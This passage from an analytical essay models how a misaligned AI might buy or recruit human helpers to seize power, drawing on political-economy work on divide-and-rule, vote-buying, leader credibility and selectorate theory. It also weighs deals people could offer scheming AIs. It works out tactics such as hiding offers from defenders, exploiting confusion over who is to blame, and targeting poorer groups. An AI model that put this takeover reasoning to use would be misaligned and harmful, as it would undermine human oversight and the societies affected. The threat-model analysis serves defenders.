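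L = 3/8 × δ/(1 − δ).

The helper suffers this loss with probability p and the penalty with probability 1 − p, so it accepts if

W ≥ (1 − p)c + pL.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.6, the attempt has an even chance of succeeding, and the penalty is 1/2, which is everything the group would enjoy in one period. L is then 0.5625. The helper wants 0.25 for the risk of punishment and about 0.28 for the risk of living under the AI, so the AI needs about 0.53.

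The ruler needed only about 0.31 in foreign aid to tax both groups at 50%, because he could add the 1/4 he would take from a group that rebelled, and a group that stayed loyal ran no risk of punishment. He also kept the aid, since nobody rebelled. The AI has to spend its 0.53 and has a 50% chance of getting nothing in return.

The size of the penalty depends on who the helper is. A group that would permanently lose all its income if the attempt failed faces a penalty of 1.25, which raises its price to 0.91. A helper that nobody could punish would charge only 0.28, slightly less than the aid the ruler needed. A government with a strong army may be nearly impossible to punish, so laws that deter an individual accomplice might do little to deter a state.

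In this model, a stronger AI's helpers are less likely to be caught on the losing side, but this lowers the price of their help only if they fear the penalty more than they fear the AI's rule. At a discount factor of 0.6, the two fears are almost equal, and the price rises slightly as the AI's chances improve, from 0.50 when the attempt is hopeless to 0.56 when it is certain to succeed. With more short-sighted helpers, at a discount factor of 0.4, the price falls from 0.50 to 0.25 over the same range.

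The helper also demands a larger payment if nobody could remove the AI once it had won, as the 50% tax assumes. If the AI instead became an ordinary ruler of the kind that Acemoglu and colleagues describe, with no foreign aid, the threat of removal would hold its tax rate to about 18%. The helper would then lose 1/6 a period instead of 3/8, and the AI could buy its help for about 0.38. People would therefore accept less to help an AI that they expected to be able to remove later, which is a reason to worry about helpers who are too confident that they could control it.

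Unlike the ruler, the AI has to be patient, because it can keep its money and do nothing. If it succeeds, it collects 0.5 in every later period, so an even chance of success is worth 0.53 to it only if its own discount factor is at least 0.68. This assumes that the AI loses only the bribe if it fails. If it expected people to shut it down after a failed attempt, it would need to be even more patient.

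### When the other group can reply

So far the other group has watched the AI make its offer and done nothing. But it too would lose L if the attempt succeeded, so it would pay up to pL, or 0.28, to keep the first group loyal. If it can make the last offer, the AI has to beat it by paying

W ≥ (1 − p)c + 2pL,

which comes to about 0.81. In the ruler's model the last offer belonged to the ruler, and it let him exploit both groups. Here it belongs to the defenders and raises the AI's costs by about half.

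The defenders can use this advantage only if they have the money when they need it. At a discount factor of 0.9, the other group would be willing to pay 1.69 but has only 0.5 a period to spend. Without savings or a loan, it could raise the AI's price from 1.94 to 2.44. If it could pay in full, it could raise the price to 3.63.

The model also treats the other group as one body. If that group were ten organisations, each would prefer the other nine to pay for the first group's loyalty, and none might pay. A group might also falsely claim that the AI had made it an offer, so that it could collect a payment for refusing.

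### The ruler's results, one by one

The ruler's most useful tool was the threat of a bribe that he never had to pay. The AI cannot rely on such a threat, because it has no power by default. If it pays nobody, nobody helps it, and democracy continues.

The AI may still get a discount by playing the groups against each other. Suppose it has 0.53 and will make the same offer to the second group if the first refuses. The second group would accept. The first group can therefore expect an attempt whatever it does, and will help for 0.25, enough to cover the risk of punishment. Each government in Shulman's scenario is in a similar position when it considers that another might take the deal. But the AI must have the full 0.53 to make the threat believable, and it must still pay the 0.25. If the first group could outbid the AI for the second group's loyalty, the threat would work only for an AI with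 at least 0.81.

The AI benefits when its opponents are short-sighted, as the ruler did. When the discount factor falls from 0.6 to 0.4, what the AI must pay a helper drops from 0.53 to about 0.38. The ruler gained more from the same change, since he no longer needed any aid. However impatient its opponents are, the AI still has to pay, because even a helper who cares nothing about the future wants 0.25 to compensate for the risk of punishment.

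Patience protects a democracy from the AI less than it protected the groups from the ruler. At a discount factor of 0.9, the ruler needs aid of 3.13 to tax without restraint, whereas the AI needs only 1.94. The AI needs less because a group that helps it has only an even chance of ending up under its rule and so gives that loss less weight, while a group that sides with the ruler is certain to go on living under him. The AI needs less aid than the ruler whenever the discount factor is above about 0.73.

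Low productivity also helps the AI, without the exception that applied to the ruler. Poverty could harm the ruler by reducing the taxes that paid for his bribe, but the AI collects no taxes before it wins. Halving productivity cuts the AI's price from 0.53 to 0.32, and the fall would be larger if the penalty shrank along with incomes. This assumes that the AI's funds come from outside the two groups. If it earned its money by selling them services, lower productivity would make its customers poorer.

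Natural resources could help or harm the ruler, but they always raise the price the AI must pay for help, because the groups own them until it wins. With a discount factor of 0.45, resources of 0.625 a period removed the ruler's need for aid. The same resources raise the AI's price from 0.40 to 0.53, because a helper risks losing its half of the resource income as well as its freedom from tax.

Resources also make power more attractive to an AI that can afford to bid for it. At the original discount factor of 0.6, resources worth 1 a period raise the price the AI must pay to 0.91 but triple what it would collect after winning. The lowest discount factor at which the attempt is worthwhile then falls from 0.68 to 0.55. The defenders' wealth therefore protects them against an AI with little money but may attract one with plenty.

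Outside money still helps the divider, and it matters more to the AI than it did to the ruler, because the AI has nothing else to offer. Losing aid forced the ruler to lower his taxes, but cutting off the AI's funds before it makes an offer would end its attempt to take power.

Inequality between the groups helps the AI, whereas it hurt the ruler. The ruler had to be able to buy off either group, so he needed enough to satisfy the more productive one. The AI can choose which group to ask for help. If one group's productivity is 1.5 and the other's is 0.5, the poorer group has little to lose from the AI's taxes and would help for 0.32, while the richer one would want 0.88. A ruler who could wait to make his offer until both groups had agreed to remove him would also choose the poorer group.

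If the richer group can make the last offer, the result reverses again. That group would pay up to 0.63 to stop the attempt, so the AI needs 0.95, up from 0.81 when the groups were equal. A richer group therefore helps a poorer one whose support the AI could buy, provided the richer group learns of the attempt in time to make its offer.

The AI's preference for the poorer group also depends on the assumption that both groups' help is equally useful. If the poorer group's help gave the AI only a one-in-four chance of success, punishment would become more likely and the group's price would rise to 0.41. The AI would then pay less than half the richer group's price for half the chance of success.

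The following table shows how much outside money each divider needs. The discount factor is 0.6 except where a row lists a different value, and the AI's figures assume an even chance of success and a penalty of 1/2.

| Case | Ruler taxing both groups at 50% | AI, if the other group cannot reply | AI, if the other group can reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Discount factor of 0.4 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
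| Productivity halved | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Natural resources worth 1 a period | 0.56 | 0.91 | 1.56 |
| Productivity of 1.5 and 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

With equal groups the AI needs more than the ruler in every row, but with unequal groups it needs much less. Societies are rarely as equal as the starting case, so the last row may be the most important for judging a threat model. The defenders' ability to reply also makes the most difference in that row, where it triples what the AI needs.

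### What the last offer is worth

Political scientists have studied the last offer in a different setting, where two lobbies compete to buy votes in a legislature. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) presents a model in which the lobbies make their offers in turn and the losing side always gets a last chance to break up the winner's coalition.

Suppose that three voters are indifferent between a new law and the status quo, and that a rival is ready to spend 1 to stop the law. Supporters of the law need two votes. If they pay only two voters, the rival can win by buying back either one, so each must get 1, and the total is 2. If they pay all three, the rival has to buy back two, so 1/2 each is enough, and the total is 1.5. Paying for a third vote that they do not need saves the supporters money, but they still spend 1.5 times what the rival was ready to spend, while the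 rival spends nothing.

The payments must be equal because the rival will try to buy the cheapest voters. *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (Fehrler and Schneider, 2019) describes the first bidder's best strategy as leaving "no soft spots". Money spent on making one voter unusually loyal is wasted if the rival can buy two others.

In *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, Banks (2000) found a mistake in Groseclose and Snyder's account of when it is cheapest to pay only a bare majority. In *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, Groseclose and Snyder (2000) accepted the correction and repaired the result by adding an assumption. The three-voter example does not depend on that assumption.

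The advantage of replying last depends on how many parties must agree. *Sequential legislative lobbying* (Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets, 2012) defines the victory threshold as the ratio by which the first bidder's budget must exceed the rival's. If the voters are indifferent, the threshold depends only on the voting rule. If k of n equal parties must agree to a change, the threshold is n/(n − k + 1).

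We can use this formula to calculate how the counting rule for defaults affects what the AI must pay. Suppose again that an AI needs eight of ten parties. It does best by paying all ten, so that the defender has to win back three. Any three payments must then add up to the defender's budget, so the AI needs about 3.3 times as much money as the defender. If it needs all ten parties, it needs ten times as much, but if one party is enough, it only has to match the defender's budget. A rule that requires many people to consent therefore makes it harder for the AI to find willing partners and also increases how much it must spend relative to the defender's budget.

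Real parties would seldom be indifferent to being ruled by an AI. Fehrler and Schneider work out what happens when voters dislike the change. When seven voters are nearly indifferent and a rival is ready to spend 60, the first bidder pays all seven a total of 109. If each voter needs almost 20 just to overcome a preference for the status quo, the first bidder pays six of them a total of 238. If the rival is ready to spend 180, a first bidder who values victory at 300 should give up.

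The voters in Groseclose and Snyder's model care about how they vote. Le Breton and colleagues assume that voters care about the outcome, as the helper in the two-group model does. If an AI pays more parties than it needs, a party whose refusal would change nothing has less reason to charge for the loss that would follow the AI's success. A bid spread over many parties could therefore be cheaper than the two-group model suggests.

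### If the defender cannot see the offer

Making the last offer helps a defender only if the defender knows about the first one. Grossman and Helpman, two economists who study lobbying, made a related objection to Groseclose and Snyder's model. They saw no reason for one lobby to wait for the other, and thought it more natural for both to make offers at the same time.

Fehrler and Schneider report two replies that Groseclose and Snyder gave to this kind of objection. The first is that a proposal for change has to beat the status quo, so its defenders can wait and react. This fits an AI challenger fairly well, since governments are already in place when it makes its bid. The second is that a coalition may have to hold together for several legislative sessions, which gives opponents repeated chances to attack it. This fits only a slow attempt, because an AI that needed its helper for a single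 act would not have to keep the helper loyal afterwards.

If both sides can keep replying, moving last is no longer an advantage. Le Breton and colleagues describe models by Dekel and others in which the lobbies take turns raising their offers. When the voters are indifferent and each lobby has a fixed budget, the lobby with more money wins. The supporters of the law in the three-voter example would then need slightly more than 1 instead of 1.5.

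Fehrler and Schneider tested what happens when the lobby defending the status quo cannot see the other lobby's offers. Students in Zurich played the two lobbies, and a computer program cast the votes. In some sessions the defender saw the other lobby's offers before replying, and in others both lobbies chose at the same time.

The difference was clearest in the case where the first lobby should give up, with hostile voters and a defender ready to spend 180. The first lobby never won when the defender could see its offers, but won 47.5% of the time when the defender had to guess. In the six other cases with seven voters, the first lobby should in theory have won every time when its offers were visible. It won between 49% and 80% of the time, compared with 75% to 92.5% when its offers were hidden.

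The theory does not predict that hiding the offers would help in those six cases. Fehrler and Schneider attribute most of the first lobby's losses to its own poor choices, and a defender who can see a badly designed set of offers knows where to attack it. A capable AI would presumably make fewer mistakes than the students did, so it might gain less from secrecy when it already had enough money, though it could still gain a great deal when it did not.

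Secrecy should also make the bid cheaper. In one case with three voters and a defender ready to spend 2, the predicted cost to the first lobby falls from 5 to 2.25 when the defender cannot see its offers, and its chance of winning is still at least 96%. But the students in the experiment offered about 6.5 in total when the defender could see the offers and 6.7 when it could not. The experiment is therefore better evidence that secrecy raises a bid's chance of success than that it lowers the cost.

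In all these sessions the defender at least knew it had a rival. A real defender might not know that anyone was making offers, and so would not reply. In the two-group model, an AI with funds of 0.6 would fail if the other group could reply but would otherwise find a helper.

### When defenders do not know whom to blame

A defender might also see an attack but respond against the wrong party. The research organisation RAND ran an exercise in which officials and analysts faced this problem. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, October 2025) describes four runs of the scenario, Robot Insurgency, held over two months from the spring of 2025.

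Each run lasted two hours. The players played senior members of the United States National Security Council and had to recommend a response to the president. Of the 50 players across the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

In the first half, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

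The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move quickly to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. Smith and colleagues report that the players saw these options as mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

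Unlike in the two-group model, the AI in the scenario pays nobody and makes no promises, but its opponents might still turn on one another. If real governments behaved the same way, an AI could get for free the division it must buy in the model, at least until someone identified it. In the model of Che and colleagues, the bystander similarly stays out of the fight when it misjudges whom the attacker is targeting.

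The exercise is only weak evidence that this would happen. Nobody played China, so the runs cannot show whether a Chinese government would have retaliated, cooperated or blamed the AI first. The players recommended actions to a fictional president and did not face the consequences. Smith and colleagues changed the scenario slightly between runs, and they report which issues came up and in how many runs, but not how many players preferred each response. The series was called Day After AGI (artificial general intelligence), so the players may have suspected an AI sooner than real officials would.

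The exercise also doesn't test bribery. Because the AI never communicated, no player had to decide whether to accept an offer from it or had the chance to outbid it for someone else's loyalty. A test of the last offer would need players who represented different governments, private offers to some of them, and a comparison of runs with and without those offers being visible to the others. Smith and colleagues suggest that future runs might let players trace the attack quickly, which would at least show whether knowing the culprit changes what they recommend.

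Some of the players' proposals did not depend on knowing the culprit. The players wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and prepare ways to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted to set up a private channel to China, before any crisis, for dealing with a rogue AI.

In the two-group model, stronger defences of this kind would lower the AI's chance of success. If they cut it from one half to one quarter, the payment the helper requires would hardly change, at about 0.52, because the helper would face a greater risk of punishment but a smaller risk of living under the AI. The AI would pay almost as much for half the chance of success, so it would find the attempt worthwhile only if its discount factor were at least 0.80, instead of 0.68. A very patient AI would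 still try, but it would fail more often, and the defences would work even if the defenders had not seen the AI's offer and did not know who made it.

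## Test whether promises of later reward would be believed

An AI that cannot pay a helper in advance could instead promise a reward after victory. In the two-group model, the helper charges 0.53, partly because it expects the AI to tax it like everyone else. If the helper believed that the AI would never tax it, it would help for 0.25. If it also believed that it would receive all the other group's taxes, it would help for 0.06, about a ninth of the original price. Promises could therefore replace most of the payment if the helper believed them. But an AI that kept both promises would collect nothing from either group, so the helper has good reason to doubt that it would keep them.

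### What a leader can promise before he has won

Myerson's model of the autocrat's credibility problem suits an AI challenger better than the ruler models do, because it begins before anyone has won. Leaders compete to rule an island that yields income R every year. To take power, a leader must defeat the current ruler in battle. He must then defeat later challengers, who arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year. If λ is 0.2, a challenger arrives every five years on average.

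Captains fight the battles. They could be officers who bring troops or party workers who bring votes. A leader with n captains defeats a rival with m captains with probability

nˢ / (nˢ + mˢ),

where s measures how much numbers matter. Equal forces always have an even chance. If s is 1.5, the value in Myerson's main example, a leader with twice as many captains as his rival wins 74% of the time.

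Each captain bears a cost, c, whenever he fights. In return, the leader promises him a yearly income, y, for as long as the leader stays in power. Everyone discounts the future at a rate δ. This is a rate of interest, so a higher δ means more impatience, whereas a higher discount factor means less. An income of y until the next challenge is worth y/(δ + λ) on the day of victory, and the captain receives it only if his side wins. With p for the chance of winning, he fights if p × y/(δ + λ) is at least c, so the lowest wage that motivates him is

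y = c(δ + λ)/p.

At this wage a captain only breaks even on later battles, so they drop out of the sum.

In Myerson's example, the ruler's revenue R is 90 a year, a captain's cost c of supporting a leader in battle is 5, the discount rate δ is 0.05, and challengers arrive at a rate λ of 0.2 a year. A leader whose force matches his rival's has to promise each captain 2.5 a year.

Before the battle, the leader would promise this to 20 captains. After it, paying them would take 50 of his 90 a year. If he stopped paying, he would keep all 90 until the next challenger arrived, then lose because nobody would fight for him. Cheating has a present value of 360 to him and paying only 267, so captains who can work this out will not join a force of 20. With 12 captains, paying is worth 400, more than cheating, so they can believe him.

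### Why supporters need to meet

This comparison assumes that a leader who cheats one captain loses them all. Myerson also considers an absolute leader, who deals with each captain separately. If he cheats one, that captain leaves, but the others do not find out and keep fighting for their old wage. With 14 captains on each side, he would gain by secretly dropping two. The largest force he can credibly promise to pay in an even match is 12 captains.

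A leader can do better by gathering his captains in a court, where they learn how he treats each of them. Myerson calls a court weak if its members can punish a cheating leader only by refusing to fight for him in the next battle. The leader keeps his word if

(R − ny)/(δ + λ − λp) ≥ R/(δ + λ).

The left-hand side is the value of paying n captains, who win each later battle with probability p. The right-hand side is the value of keeping everything until the next challenger wins. Rearranging the inequality shows that the captains' pay can take up at most a fraction λp/(δ + λ) of the leader's income. For evenly matched sides, p is one half, and putting in the lowest wage gives

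n ≤ λR / (4c(δ + λ)²).

A leader gains nothing by cheating his captains if a strong court can remove him at once, so he can credibly promise them anything up to his whole income.

The table shows the largest force each leader can credibly pay at different values of λ, with Myerson's other numbers unchanged. Some sizes are fractions because the model doesn't restrict forces to whole numbers.

| λ | Average wait for a challenger | Absolute leader | Weak court | Strong court | Largest share of income a weak court can secure |
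|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 years | 12.0 | 14.4 | 36 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 20 years | 18.0 | 22.5 | 90 | 25% |
| 0.01 | 100 years | 9.6 | 12.5 | 150 | 8% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 years | 1.3 | 1.7 | 176 | 1% |
| 0 | No challenger ever comes | 0 | 0 | 180 | 0% |

A weak court can secure pay for the most captains when a challenger arrives about every 20 years. Captains demand higher wages and the leader has less time to enjoy power if challengers come more often, but he has little reason to keep his captains happy if they come less often. A winner who expects no later challenge cannot make credible promises unless his own supporters could remove him.

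Competition makes a strong court even more important. Myerson finds that when λ is 0.2 and leaders can choose how many captains to recruit, each has a strong court of 30. Against a force that size, an absolute leader or one with a weak court cannot recruit anyone.

Myerson mentions Ivan the Terrible and Stalin as rulers who abused their courtiers and sowed enough suspicion to stop them from combining. Before a leader has won, keeping supporters apart in this way makes the leader's promises harder to believe, so division, which helps an established ruler, works against a challenger. An AI could talk to thousands of people separately and would have an obvious reason to keep them from knowing about one another, but then none of them would learn whether it had cheated the others. Myerson suggests that al-Qaeda's effectiveness may have depended on a secure base for the same reason, because activists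 needed somewhere to meet one another and their leaders.

The size of this effect depends on what the supporters could do if they met. In the example, moving from separate dealings to a weak court adds only 2.4 captains, while moving to a strong court adds 24. An AI would therefore lose little by isolating helpers who could only refuse further help, but much more by isolating helpers who could otherwise have removed it.

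### Why the size of the prize does not settle the question

The limits in the table rise in proportion to the leader's income and fall in proportion to the cost of helping him. An AI might expect to win far more than an island. If the prize were the whole world economy, which produces more than $100 trillion a year, the 1% that a weak court can secure when λ is 0.001 would be over $1 trillion a year. Some help might also be so small and safe that a modest reward would satisfy the helper. In the model, an AI could therefore make some credible promises even if it would seldom face a challenge.

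However, Myerson's leader is certain to lose the next battle without his captains, whereas an AI might be able to defend itself. If it would win half its later battles with human captains and 40% without them, the number of captains it could credibly promise to pay drops from 14.4 to 4.2 when λ is 0.2. If it would win just as often without them, the number is zero, however large the prize.

Myerson's main result carries over to a misaligned AI because he derives it for leaders who still have to win power. The AI would be more tightly constrained than a human leader if it had less use for supporters after winning.

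### Supporters whom the winner could drop

Even a winner who needs some supporters may not need the ones who helped him win. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, make this the central difference between an incumbent and a challenger. They distinguish the selectorate, everyone with a say in choosing the leader, from the winning coalition, the smaller group whose support the leader needs. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members and the winning coalition its central committee.

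Members of the incumbent's coalition can expect to stay in it, but they cannot be sure of a place in the challenger's. In the model, each person has a slight personal liking for each leader, and a leader prefers to keep supporters who like him. Everyone knows who likes the incumbent, but nobody learns who likes the challenger until he takes office. He may then replace some of the people who put him there. If he needs W supporters out of a selectorate of S, anyone who defects to him has a W/S chance of belonging to his lasting coalition.

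*Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), a set of lecture slides from the University of Chicago, uses a simpler version to show how much this helps the incumbent. Suppose a government has 1,000 to spend and needs 10 supporters from a pool of 100 people. A challenger can promise 100 to each of his future supporters, but each person has only a one-in-ten chance of being among them, so the promise is worth 10 to each person. The incumbent can keep her 10 supporters by paying each slightly more than 10, which costs about 100 in total and leaves her about 900.

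An AI might need very few people after victory, or none. If it needed none, W/S would be zero, and a promise of personal reward would be worth nothing to anyone who understood this. People with rare skills would have more reason to believe such a promise. If only 12 people could run a factory that the AI depended on, and it needed 10 of them, each would have a five-in-six chance of being kept. An AI's promises should therefore be most believable to specialists, for as long as it could not replace them.

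The challenger's handicap is smaller if he offers something that benefits everyone, because people can enjoy it without being in his coalition. In the slides, each person gains 1 from such a public good. A challenger includes it in his offer if it costs less than S, while an incumbent provides it only if it costs less than W. With the numbers above, a public good that costs 50 would appear in the challenger's offer but not in the incumbent's. An AI might promise cures for diseases or cheap energy, but people would still have to believe that the AI would provide them. Such promises are also a poor tool for divide-and-rule, because a benefit for everyone gives no particular group a reason to break with the rest.

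The evidence for selectorate theory is mixed. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that the theory's best-known statistical tests are biased because they omit relevant variables. Their criticism concerns the claim that coalition size explains most of democracy's effects, and it does not show that a challenger's supporters can trust him. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, in *Political Life Cycles*, find that leaders provide fewer total benefits the longer they hold power. This fits the idea that leaders give less as they become secure, but it does not show how they treat the people who first helped them.

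### How an AI might try to be believed

If the AI pays in advance, recruits don't have to trust it, but it has to trust them not to take the money and do nothing. A challenger may also lack the money. In Myerson's model, an absolute leader can recruit new captains if he pays each an advance of y/λ, which shows that he has not hired more people than he intends to keep. The advance is largest when a winner would be safest and his promises are hardest to believe. When λ is 0.2, it is 12.5, or two and a half times a captain's cost of fighting. When λ is 0.001, it is 510, about a hundred times that cost.

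The AI and its helper could instead exchange small payments for small services, and each could stop if the other cheated. This can work while both expect the exchange to continue. It does not help with the service that puts the AI in power, because the AI may then have no reason to keep paying.

An AI that continued to need human help would have a reason to keep rewarding people. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, calculates how great that need must be. In the model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. An AI that cares nothing for people gives them a share only because it needs their labour, institutions and infrastructure. If AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, people need a fifth of the resources to be as well off as before AI. If a fifth is also enough to sustain the work the AI needs, both sides can gain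 from a bargain only while the AI would lose more than a fifth of its output without human help.

An AI that needed no help would still have a reason to share if people could damage it badly enough. With the same numbers, people would have to be able to destroy more than a fifth of what the AI could produce with all the resources. Mohseni expects the AI's dependence on people and the relative damage they could do to decline as AI becomes more capable, but this is an assumption of the model. If new tasks for people kept appearing, the dependence might last.

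A helper has to consider how much the AI will depend on it later as well as now. An AI could need a chip factory's workers when it makes its promise and replace them with robots ten years later. Drawing on earlier work about the causes of war, Mohseni notes that when one side is growing stronger, the other has little reason to believe that the rising side will honour the present bargain later. The declining side may therefore prefer to act early.

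Rival AIs could keep λ above zero, and an AI that expected a challenge from another system about every 20 years (λ = 0.05) would have a reason to reward its captains. But recruits would need to believe that the rivals would survive and that human help would still affect the outcome. The winner would also have a strong reason to eliminate its rivals. If it reduced λ from 0.05 to 0.001, the number of supporters it would be willing to reward would fall from 22.5 to 1.7. Victory could therefore undermine a promise that looked credible during the contest.

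An AI might also build a reputation by keeping many smaller promises. A good record shows that the AI keeps its word when it expects to need trust again. The record is weaker evidence about a promise that falls due when the AI no longer needs anyone's trust, because an AI that intended to cheat at the end would have reason to keep its promises until then.

It may not even be clear whose reputation is at stake when an AI makes a promise. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that two copies of the same model can have different goals because users gave them different instructions. One copy of Claude might be booking a flight to Istanbul and another one to Copenhagen, and neither could easily tell whether the other was a partner or a competitor. The paper predicts that agents in this position will hedge and protect themselves. A human recruit would have the same problem, since a promise from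 one copy might not bind the others or the model that later replaced them.

The remaining possibility is a commitment that others can check. Human leaders sometimes make one by giving other people the means to remove them. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain dictators only when they give other members of the elite real access to the state's power. Leaders are most likely to accept such constraints when they take office in a weak position. An AI that needed helpers would be weak in this sense, so it might be willing to let them keep control of the computers it ran on. The helpers would then resemble a strong court, the only kind whose limit in the table stays high when no outside challenger ever comes.

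The helpers would need to be sure that the AI had no copies elsewhere and could not take back control of the computers. They might instead ask to inspect the AI's goals, or to see it alter itself so that it could not break its word. Either would require a reliable way to read a model's intentions and proof that the model being inspected was the one that would rule. Developers with the same method could use it to detect the misalignment before the AI recruited anyone. Better verification methods would therefore help defenders at least as much as a challenger, provided that developers had access to them and used them.

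### Deals that defenders could offer

People could also make offers to a misaligned AI, and researchers increasingly study whether either side would believe the other. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that present law pushes people and capable misaligned AIs towards conflict. In their model, each side can attack or leave the other alone, and shutting down or retraining the AI counts as a human attack. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

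A contract not to attack would not solve this, because if the AI broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend giving AIs the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue. For instance, an AI could develop a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 of them are worth more than a successful attack. Courts can enforce these contracts because each is too small to threaten the courts.

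Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But with a low enough discount factor, even an endless series of exchanges is worth less than 5,000. For the exchanges to be worth more, the discount factor from one to the next has to be above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, that is a yearly discount factor of about 0.80, which a patient AI could easily have. More frequent or more valuable trade would make the condition easier to meet. Even when it is met, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack still does better by fighting, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee that either side will trust the other enough to choose it.

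Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. In one experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This is good evidence that economic interests can change attitudes to a conflict, but weaker evidence about how a party would act if it could seize everything and no longer needed its trading partner. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if people have nothing left to offer, although they think human labour could stay valuable long after AI surpasses people at every task. Mohseni is less hopeful and concludes that trade cannot replace alignment once people have lost their leverage.

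Other proposals focus on AIs that are still too weak to take over. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers paying AIs to cooperate if they are secretly working against their developers. In *Linkpost*, a summary by one of that proposal's authors, Buck (2025) grants that an AI powerful enough to take over would probably refuse. A weaker one might have no better option than to reveal its misalignment in exchange for payment.

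*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that AIs too strong to accept a deal may arrive soon after AIs that developers can control without one. The people negotiating might also lack the authority to offer what the AI wants. For example, a research group could not promise it a share of the distant future or prevent its developer from retraining it.

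Defenders still have an important advantage over an AI recruiting for a takeover, because they can ask for things they can check before they give the reward. The LessWrong post gives the example of an AI pointing out where its copies had colluded to sabotage safety research. Researchers could look for the sabotage at once. An AI's promise not to attempt a takeover is much harder to check, so the post favours deals that both sides can complete and verify soon. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* likewise lists verifying compliance as an open problem.

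Promises to an AI can be hard to believe too. Salib and Goldstein doubt that people would keep a promise never to switch off a misaligned AI, because keeping it would go against their interests and they might prefer to act before the AI became stronger. Small contracts are more credible because both sides gain from them, and because courts and companies already have reasons to protect their reputations. An AI that planned to overthrow those institutions could not rely on them to back its promises to recruits.

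### Would recruits reason this way?

The captains in Myerson's model foresee what the leader will want to do after he wins, but real recruits have made serious mistakes about this. Myerson acknowledges that rulers such as Stalin tyrannised their own supporters, and treats these as exceptional cases in which early supporters failed to foresee how the leader would behave. This explanation makes the cases consistent with his theory, but it also means that a leader can win with promises he has no reason to keep, if enough people believe him.

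The credibility problem is a better defence against plans that require many willing helpers than against plans that require one. Suppose that 100 people could each give the AI the help it wanted, and that each had an independent 2% chance of mistakenly believing its promise. The chance that at least one would believe it is about 87%. If the AI needed most of them, it would also have to persuade more typical people.

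Partial belief also lowers the price. In the two-group model, a helper who thought there was an even chance that the AI would exempt it from tax and give it the other group's taxes would charge 0.30 in advance instead of 0.53. Even a helper who was not naive might believe this much if it overestimated how long the AI would need it, and people who are good at their jobs could easily make that mistake.

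Some recruits might not know they were dealing with an AI, and would judge the promise by the reputation of the person or company that seemed to be making it. Others might help because they shared the AI's apparent aims, so the AI would not need to promise them much. Myerson's limits do not apply to either group in the usual way, because the first is mistaken about who will owe the reward and the second already wants the outcome.

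Governments and large companies should be harder to deceive, because they employ people to study what a partner will do once it becomes stronger. They might still accept a bad offer if they feared a rival would accept it first. Defenders who want to discourage them from accepting may do better to show how little an AI would need its helpers after it had won than to prove that it is dishonest.

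## Work out the price of the first supporters

Even a recruit who believed everything an AI promised would want to know whether the attempt was likely to succeed, which depends on how many other people join. Each possible recruit may hold back only because the others do. The same doubt among a ruler's opponents protects him without his having to spend anything, but a challenger has to pay people to join despite it.

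### Why doubt favours whoever is in place

Imagine three citizens who could overthrow a ruler. A revolt's chance of success is 0% with no rebels, 20% with one, 50% with two and 100% with all three. Each citizen who joins loses 1, whether or not the revolt succeeds. If it succeeds, every citizen gains 3, including any who stayed at home.

Someone who rebels alone raises the chance of success by 0.2, which is worth 0.6 to him. Joining one other rebel raises it by 0.3, worth 0.9. Both gains are less than the cost of rebelling, but joining two others raises the chance by 0.5, worth 1.5, which exceeds the cost. Everyone revolting is therefore an equilibrium, and so is everyone staying at home. As long as people expect one another to stay at home, the ruler survives without spending anything.

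A rebel leader could guarantee a revolt by paying people in advance. One citizen would need just over 0.4 to join even if he were alone. A second, knowing that the first would certainly join, would need just over 0.1, and the third would then join without payment. The ruler could rule out a revolt for about the same total by paying one citizen just over 0.5 to stay at home, because the other two would not rebel without him. But while people expect no revolt, only the rebel leader needs to pay for certainty.

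Mutual doubt therefore helps the defenders when a misaligned AI seeks new powers, but it helps the AI when several institutions would have to act together to shut it down.

Economists study such offers as contracts with externalities, meaning that one person's decision to accept changes what acceptance is worth to the others. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, asked what happens when the person making the offers cannot steer people to the equilibrium he prefers, or cannot offer them different terms. Either limit reduces how much he can trade with them if people are more eager to accept when others do, but makes little or no difference if they are less eager.

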